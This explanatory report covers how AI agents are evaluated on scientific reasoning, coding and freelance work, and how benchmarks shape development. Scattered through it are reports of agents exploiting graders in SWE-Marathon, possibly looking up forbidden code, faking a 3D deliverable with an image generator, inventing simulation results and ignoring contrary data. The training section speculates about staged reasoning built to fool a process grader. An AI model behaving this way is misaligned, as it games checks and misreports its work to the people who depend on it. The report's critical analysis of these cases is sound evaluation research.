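Ríos-García and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate what determines whether an agent succeeds. They first estimated each language model's knowledge and reasoning abilities from its answers to separate sets of multiple-choice questions covering every domain. Measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, the domain and version of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

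In the abstract, the 41.4% is attributed to the base model as a whole, but in the appendix the base model's full contribution, from knowledge and reasoning together, is 45.2%. Neither number measures whether agents test their hypotheses, because "reasoning ability" here means performance on 20 to 29 quiz questions per domain. With only three models, it is also hard to separate reasoning from other things that make one model better than another.

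Despite the scaffold's 1.5%, its effect differed greatly between language models. Averaged over all 17 versions of the tasks, Claude scored 53% in ReAct and 49% with structured tool calls, and GPT-4o scored 22% and 20%. But GPT-OSS scored 4% in ReAct and 32% with structured tool calls. It produced malformed responses in 41% of its runs. The statistical model assumes that a scaffold has the same effect on every language model, so it can't represent a scaffold that drastically lowers the scores of only one.

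Both scaffolds were also very basic, as the researchers acknowledge. More elaborate ones can greatly improve results. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored much higher on CORE-Bench when it ran in Claude Code. The study's claim that better scaffolds alone can't fix agents' reasoning therefore goes beyond its evidence.

Other researchers are already trying this fix. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, describe a scaffold that makes the agent record its hypotheses, tests, evidence and beliefs as separate, explicit steps. On research tasks in materials science, their agent went through the full cycle, while agents that only made plans did not. More capable models made fuller use of it. In *EvoSCM* (2026), agents express their beliefs as a runnable causal model that an experiment can prove wrong.

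### Evidence from newer models

All three models in the study are old by late-2026 standards, and nobody appears to have published Corral results for current ones. The closest thing to a replication is Zhang and Li's *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), which tests whether newer agents' answers depend on the data they receive.

They took 18 multiple-choice questions about datasets of single cells and edited the data behind each one. One edit removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting the gene in question. Another reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. They ran the same agents on the original and edited data, and also asked the questions with no data.

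| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Correct and responsive to both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The Claude agents were right 95% of the time on average, but still 83% of the time without any data. Only 41% of their runs gave the right answer and also responded to both edits. One agent had to say which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. It noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the data but answered PECAM1 anyway, because it was "the only option left".

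Some of this behavior is sensible. The questions offered no way to say the data were insufficient, so agents could reasonably answer by ruling out the other options. When Zhang and Li added that choice, Claude agents gave the original answer less than half as often after the evidence was removed. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict a well-known fact. But a biologist who suspected a faulty dataset would say so, and most of the agents that stuck to the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict.

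To test whether prior knowledge kept the agents from following the data, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the tasks with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data hardly changed. With the names hidden, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could evidently analyze the data well enough, but often gave the familiar answer when they recognized the gene.

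Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, provide more direct evidence that models can revise their beliefs correctly. They compared models' revisions with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

P(hypothesis given the result) ∝ P(result if the hypothesis is true) × P(hypothesis before the test)

In the ions example, suppose the chemist has narrowed the metal to silver or mercury and thinks silver is 70% likely. The solid then turns black, which has a 1% chance with silver and a 95% chance with mercury. Multiplying each metal's initial probability by its chance of producing a black solid gives 0.007 for silver and 0.285 for mercury, so the chemist should now consider silver only about 2% likely.

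Filbry and colleagues invented eight kinds of protein and six experiments for telling them apart, so that no model could answer from memory. With reasoning modes off, models ended up assigning the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would. With reasoning modes on, newer models came very close to the ideal in the simpler version of the task. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, but matched the ideal reasoner once it could use Python.

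This weakens any claim that language models can't revise beliefs. GPT-4o has no reasoning mode, so its failures in Corral may be weak evidence about newer models. But Filbry and colleagues gave the models the possible hypotheses and the probability of each result, then asked them to update. A scientist has to notice when a result should change their beliefs, often without having already thought of the right hypothesis. Zhang and Li's agents had trouble noticing this even though they could do the analysis.

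Reading an agent's reasoning can't settle the matter either. Zhang and Li show that two agents could produce identical runs on one dataset and still react differently if the data changed. A reader can't tell from a single run which kind of agent produced it, even with the written reasoning, which may not reflect what led to the answer. This objection applies to Corral's graphs as well as to ordinary scores. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) reduces the problem by crediting a stated belief only when the agent also did something to test it. Changing the evidence is still the only way to see whether the answer would change too.

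### The case that agents are not built for discovery

In their position paper, published in May 2026 and since revised, Bisht and colleagues argue more broadly that language-model agents are unsuited to autonomous discovery in the natural sciences because of how companies train and test them, though they accept that AI is a useful collaborator. They blame the McNamara fallacy, the lack of laboratory knowledge in published papers, training that favors conventional ideas, and benchmarks that don't measure discovery. They cite the Corral study as evidence that agents rarely revise beliefs, but two of them, Jablonka and Krishnan, also worked on that study, so the papers aren't fully independent.

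Bisht and colleagues argue that training models to give answers people prefer pushes the models toward the consensus. They contrast this with Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern with a symmetry that theory ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for years, but Shechtman was right and later won a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues think a language model would probably have dismissed the observation. But human experts dismissed it too, so the story is better evidence that anomalies are hard to accept than that machines are worse at accepting them.

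Their own experiment tested whether models produce similar ideas. They gave 12 models from four companies 102 papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*, and had each model write ten new hypotheses to extend each paper. The researchers mapped the hypotheses by meaning, much as Hao and colleagues had mapped papers by topic, and scored how similar they were, with a maximum score of 1.

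| Papers | Similarity within one model | Similarity between companies | Distinct ideas in ten from one model | Distinct ideas in ten from ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science | 0.72 | 0.64 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Biology | 0.76 | 0.69 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The number of distinct ideas is a statistical estimate that ranges from 1, if all ten hypotheses are identical, to 10, if they have nothing in common. Asking ten models instead of one raised this estimate by only about a fifth to a quarter, so a laboratory that consults several models would get less variety than it might expect. The Decoder reports that on another science benchmark, leading models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions.

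The experiment doesn't show that models are less original than people. The hypotheses being compared were all about the same paper, so some similarity was inevitable, and scientists given the same assignment might also have similar ideas. The experiment also doesn't show that training on human preferences is the cause, since models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. Bisht and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with that explanation.

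Their objection to benchmarks has stronger support. They cite a study by Asadi and colleagues in which models earned top scores on questions about chest X-rays without access to the images. The models had presumably learned patterns in the questions. Similarly, Zhang and Li's agents could answer most questions about cells without any data. Many science benchmarks also require one prediction, whereas in an investigation each result changes what to ask next.

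### Discoveries made with AI

The best reply to these criticisms is that AI has already contributed to discoveries in the natural sciences. Zhang and Li mention a team of agents that designed nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, which worked in laboratory tests. Bisht and colleagues mention an AI system that proposed a drug candidate for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. Anthropic (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a general formula in physics that its human co-authors hadn't found.

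Bisht and colleagues reply that people chose the problem and defined success in each of their examples. Even AlphaFold solved a problem that scientists had stated precisely about fifty years earlier. In the physics case too, people chose the problem and verified the formula. This is a good reply to anyone who considers these systems autonomous, but the nanobodies still worked, and a solution is no less of an achievement because a human chose the problem.

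GNoME, an AI system for finding new materials, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which other researchers had independently made 736 by the time the work was published. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so this isn't a success rate. But when the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri assessed the proposals, the overwhelming majority failed on novelty, usefulness or how practical they were to make. GNoME was good at finding structures calculated to be stable, which is what it was built to do.

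### When the route to an answer matters

Ríos-García and colleagues think an agent that ignores contrary evidence gives us no reason to trust its next answer, even if its current one is correct. Some people would say instead that only reliability counts. If an agent is right often enough, it shouldn't matter whether its notes look like a textbook account of the scientific method, which human scientists don't always follow either. This is a form of reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

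Much of the disagreement disappears when someone can check the result independently. If a nanobody binds to its target in the laboratory, or a computer verifies a proof, how the agent produced it matters little. An agent that proposes a hundred candidates with poor reasoning can still be valuable if testing them is cheap and one of them works.

Without such a check, people have to rely on the agent's record, which comes mostly from questions with known answers. Suppose established knowledge gives the right answer to 90 of 100 questions, and the data contradict it on the other ten. An agent that answers from established knowledge and never looks at the data will score 90%, but it will miss the ten questions from which scientists would have learned something new. If the benchmark leaves those ten out, the agent will score 100%, the same as one that analyzes every dataset correctly.

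*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce astronomy papers, points out that autonomous discovery is hard to evaluate because nobody yet knows the right answer to a new question. Asking a second model to judge the answer may not help much if it has learned the same conventional view. Bisht and colleagues argue that human scientists are biased too, but that replication and criticism by others eventually correct many of their mistakes.

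How an agent reached a result also matters when checking the result is possible but slow. A laboratory that needs months to test a battery material can try only a few of an agent's suggestions. Choosing which ones to test is much easier if the agent reports the results that count against each suggestion.

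## Whether better tests would change what gets built

Most proposals for improving agent benchmarks fall into four groups. A proposal can make scores more accurate without changing what companies build, so the table lists what each group can fix and its drawbacks.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harder software tests | Scores too close to the maximum, unfair hidden details | Thousands of dollars to test one model |
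| Private or newly written tasks | Memorized solutions | Outsiders can't check secret tasks, and new ones soon grow old |
| Published audits | Buyers' trust in faulty tests | Many hours of expert review |
| Tests of other work, or of reasoning | Neglected abilities | Human graders, or models that learn to look competent |

### Whole programs and larger changes

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a working program and its user documentation, but none of its source code. The agent has to write a program that behaves the same way, in any programming language and without internet access. The 200 original programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg.

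Another agent created the hidden tests by running each original program with many inputs and recording the results. The median program has 770 tests. An agent taking the benchmark can also run the original, so it can discover any behavior the tests check and never has to guess the function names a developer chose.

None of the nine models in the May 2026 experiments fully reproduced any program. The scoring is strict, since a copy with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests would pass them all only 46% of the time. But even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. Newer models may do much better.

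ProgramBench doesn't penalize badly organized code, because its tests check only a program's behavior. Among copies that passed at least three quarters of their tests, the median had 3 files, compared with 15 in the originals. Maintainers might well object to a program squeezed into so few files. A copy could also be far slower than the original and still pass.

DeepSWE, from the training-data company Datacurve, is closer to SWE-bench. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them. The solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro, although the instructions are shorter. One task in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* is to extend a small programming language so that users can select every second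 or third item in a list.

In June, Datacurve removed some unreliable tests from DeepSWE and moved the grading to a clean environment. DeepSWE (2026) reports that the scores and rankings hardly changed. Claude Fable 5 then led with 70%. By November, LLM Reference listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 75.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 74.3%, and OpenAI reported 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. These three scores differ by less than two tasks, and Moonshot ran Kimi in a different scaffold from the one on the public leaderboard, so within months DeepSWE had become a poor way to choose among the leading models.

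Harder tests also cost more to run. In June, the DeepSWE leaderboard put the average cost of an attempt by Fable 5 at $21.63. Four attempts at every task would cost

113 × 4 × $21.63 ≈ $9,800

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a test of 34 tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 20 hours per attempt, or up to 3,400 hours for one model. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt on its 20 tasks. They solved fewer than 30% of the tasks and tried to exploit the grader or the environment in 13.8% of attempts. Donoho thinks shared tests speed up research by letting groups rerun a rival's result and try an improvement, which a small group can't easily do when tests need this much time and computing.

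Some new coding tests measure abilities that SWE-bench does not. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, requires code that meets the standards of high-quality production software, according to Anthropic. A test from the data company Snorkel AI (2026) scores models by how many tasks they solve "tastefully". In July, three leading models each solved 33 tasks this way, but only 13 of those tasks were solved by all three, so models with the same score differed widely in what they could do.

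If benchmarks influence what developers build, most of the new ones will push them toward agents that can handle more difficult software. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, cites at least six other recent benchmarks of long programming jobs.

### Tests that outsiders cannot check

A company can prevent leaks by keeping its test secret, and AI companies increasingly advertise their scores on such tests. Ganhotra gives three examples from 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't describe the tasks or test other companies' models. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its previous model on an internal coding test. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, promoted its Composer 2.5 model with a score on its own benchmark, CursorBench.

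Nobody outside these companies can check the scores, or even judge how precise they are. GPT-5.5's 4.6-point gain could mean 46 more tasks solved out of 1,000, or two more out of 43.

An internal test may still be a good way to direct a company's own work. The company can base the test on problems its customers have, and replace it when it stops being useful. But outside researchers can't work on a secret test, so it can't attract them to a problem. If companies come to rely mainly on internal tests, improving the public ones will have less effect on what they build.

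Organizations that don't sell models can also base tests on their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch can learn a lot from this about which of its tasks to delegate, but other employers have different work and standards.

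*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) treats leakage as a central problem and recommends competitions. A competition can give every entrant the same new problems before any solutions are online, and publish the problems afterward so that anyone can inspect them. However, each round needs new problems, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare.

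### What an audit trail would contain

Ganhotra's own proposal is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- any details the tests require but the instructions don't mention
- what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark known to have fewer faults

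He would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a second score could help. Suppose an agent passes 470 of the 500 tasks, including 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed. It scores 94% overall and 98% on the other 418 tasks. Its 73% on the flawed tasks is more revealing, because it could mean the agent memorized answers. Only OpenAI can calculate these separate scores for a real model, because it hasn't published its labels for the flawed tasks.

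Audits take a lot of expert time. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers carried out 1,430 task reviews. OpenAI sees a growing role for AI agents in this work, and its agent-assisted review produced an estimate of the number of broken tasks that was broadly similar to the engineers' estimate.

AI reviewers are less dependable when they judge how an agent behaved. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but forbade them to look up the original source code. A majority of nine AI judges concluded that three of the models had cheated on 20% to 36% of tasks. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks, so the researchers decided to keep internet access blocked.

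An audit trail would mainly help buyers. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. If those buyers stopped trusting unaudited scores, AI companies would have less reason to pursue such scores, but an audit can't create interest in an ability that nobody tests.

### Office work and freelance projects

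GDPval tests that kind of neglected ability. OpenAI introduced it in September 2025 with tasks that experienced professionals from 44 occupations based on their own work. For each task, the AI has to make something a worker might produce, such as a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals then compare the AI's result with a human's without knowing which is which.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Remote Labor Index* that models had already come close to human quality on GDPval. But they considered GDPval's tasks too limited to show whether AI could complete whole projects, so they collected 240 real projects, mainly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours.

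The agent receives the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects for which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The researchers publish ten projects as examples and keep the other 230 private to prevent leaks.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of that name. Part of the increase up to July came from a better setup, which gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticize their work. But Fable 5.2's immediate predecessor scored 17.9% in Anthropic's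 table, so the latest jump probably comes mostly from the model.

Even this broad test leaves out work that is hard to grade. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to people and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

Human grading is slow, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. GDPval's automated grader also agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

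In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. Its picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right software to notice. If a company trained an AI using rewards from a judge that didn't open the file, it would teach the AI to produce more fakes.

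### Training agents to investigate

The same danger applies to training agents in scientific reasoning. The Corral study found that older agents often ignored evidence or never tested their hypotheses. A company could try to correct this by rewarding the process as well as the answer:

reward = *A* + *w* × *P*

*A* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. *P*, between 0 and 1, is the share of desirable steps that a grader finds in the run, such as testing a hypothesis and dropping it when the evidence contradicts it. The company chooses *w*, the weight given to *P*. If *w* is 0.5, an agent that guesses correctly without any of these steps earns 1, and one that takes all of them and answers correctly earns 1.5. An agent that takes all of them but answers incorrectly still earns 0.5, so training can encourage good habits even in runs where they don't lead to the right answer.

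But the agent writes much of the record that the grader reads. It could deliberately propose a false hypothesis, run a test that is certain to refute it, and report that it revised its view. Something similar happened in instruction-following training, where models learned to satisfy the rules while giving worse answers. Mazeika and colleagues had a related problem with checklists for freelance work, because a project could meet every requirement and still look unprofessional. If nine AI judges can't agree on whether an agent looked up forbidden code, they will probably have more trouble telling a real revision from a staged one.

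A company could instead reward only the answer, so that nobody would have to read the agent's reasoning. It would use tasks that an agent can't get right without investigating. Zhang and Li's edited datasets suggest one way to do this. The agent would analyze two versions of the same data, one with the evidence reversed, and earn a reward only if it got both right. An agent that answers from memory would give the same answer twice and earn no reward.

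Simulated laboratories suit this method because a program can hide a different answer each time. For example, a trainer could generate thousands of unknown-ion samples like Corral's. The training would also need some faulty data, with a reward for reporting the fault, or the model might learn to treat every dataset as reliable. But a simulation can't teach an agent any chemistry that the simulation's programmers don't know, including the unexplained impurities that real experiments produce.

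ProgramBench already does something similar for software. An agent has to choose inputs, observe what the original program does, and work out the rule behind it, which Yang and colleagues call "hypothesis-driven exploration". They say their method can also produce training data. We don't know whether habits learned on such tasks would carry over to laboratory science, and there is reason to doubt it, because training on Python repairs produced only small gains in other programming languages.

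### How an index decides what counts

Many people look at a combined ranking instead of individual tests, so whoever chooses the tests and their weights influences which abilities seem important. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* gives equal weight to three tests: 132 software tasks from FrontierCode, 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and 124 technical questions from SWE-Atlas. Because Terminal-Bench has half as many tasks as FrontierCode, solving one more of its tasks adds about 0.5 points to the index, compared with about 0.25 for a FrontierCode task.

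The weights can determine which agent ranks first. In this invented example, Agent B wins if the three tests count equally, but Agent A wins if all tasks count equally.

| | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Atlas | Equal weight per test | Equal weight per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| Agent B | 40% | 60% | 55% | 51.7 | 49.9 |

Neither method is obviously right, because someone who wants an agent to manage servers should give more weight to command-line work, while someone who maintains a large application should give more weight to FrontierCode. The index also gives a score of zero to attempts that broke its rules against cheating, so developers have less reason to build an agent that copies answers.

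Artificial Analysis changes the components of its indexes fairly often. In 2026, it replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, then dropped DeepSWE in version 2.1. Adding FrontierCode made code quality count toward a prominent ranking, which could influence developers more than another separate quality test would. The company's general Intelligence Index also included an office-work component based on GDPval in June, according to *Behold Mythos!*. An AI company that wants to lead the general ranking therefore can't concentrate on programming alone.

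Leaving cost and speed out of an index can also affect which models get built. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in November with a score of 65, but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It produced almost four times as much text as the median model. Artificial Analysis publishes cost and speed separately, but if buyers look only at the main score, companies have an incentive to make models that generate longer reasoning even when the improvement isn't worth the price.

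### Whether a new test draws effort to a new field

AI companies now report scores for many kinds of work besides programming. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 lists 14 tests and labels only two of them as coding. The others include business workflows, robotics, protein design and operating a computer through its screen. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it mentioned computer use and web browsing before software engineering. The companies evidently consider these scores worth advertising, but they may have built the abilities because customers wanted them.

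A rising score on a test does not show that developers directed effort at it, because new models tend to improve at almost everything. Anthropic's figures for two successive versions of Fable are an example.

| Test | Kind of work | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Programming | 32.4% | 49.1% | +16.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Long software projects | 56.3% | 69.9% | +13.6 |
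| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating a computer | 83.5% | 89.3% | +5.8 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% | +20.0 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 17.9% | 41.3% | +23.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 52.6% | 74.6% | +22.0 |
| RoboDojo Sim | Simulated robotics | 27.6% | 64.9% | +37.3 |

The robotics score improved the most, but Anthropic might have worked on robotics specifically, or a general improvement such as better vision might have a large effect on that score. Changes on different tests aren't directly comparable, and a model that already scores 83.5% has little room to improve.

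Anthropic reported a result on the Remote Labor Index even though people have to grade every project. This is some evidence against the view, held by critics of convenient benchmarks, that companies ignore expensive tests. But the increase in scores doesn't show that companies trained their models for freelance work. The Center for AI Safety ran the models in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, adding only a tool for operating graphical software, so some of the progress in design and animation may be a by-product of investment in coding.

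There is more direct evidence that tests influence the companies that supply training data. Datacurve needs a way to find out whether its coding data improves models, according to AI Engineer's account of a talk by the company's Shi. Shi also reports that leading AI companies have adopted DeepSWE. A supplier can use a test to decide which data to produce, and its customers can use the same test to judge the result. Snorkel AI, another data supplier, has a grant program that supports tests of command-line work, computer use and professional workflows. Such tests could create demand for training data in those fields, though the companies may have chosen those fields because demand already existed.

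In other cases little progress followed the release of a test, as with the leading Claude models on IFBench and GPT-6 Astra on tests of the life sciences and medicinal chemistry. A test evidently isn't enough when a company has other priorities or the work is hard to train models for.

To measure a test's influence, researchers would need to compare two similar fields, only one of which receives a public test:

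effect of the test = (rise in the tested field) − (rise in the comparison field)

If scores rose from 20% to 45% in the field with the public test and from 20% to 38% in the comparison field, the test's estimated effect would be 7 of the 25 points gained, and the other 18 would reflect general progress. For the estimate to be reliable, the two fields would have to be equally attractive to customers and equally easy to improve. Researchers would also have to start measuring both fields before the public test came out, and keep their test of the comparison field private so that companies couldn't train for it.
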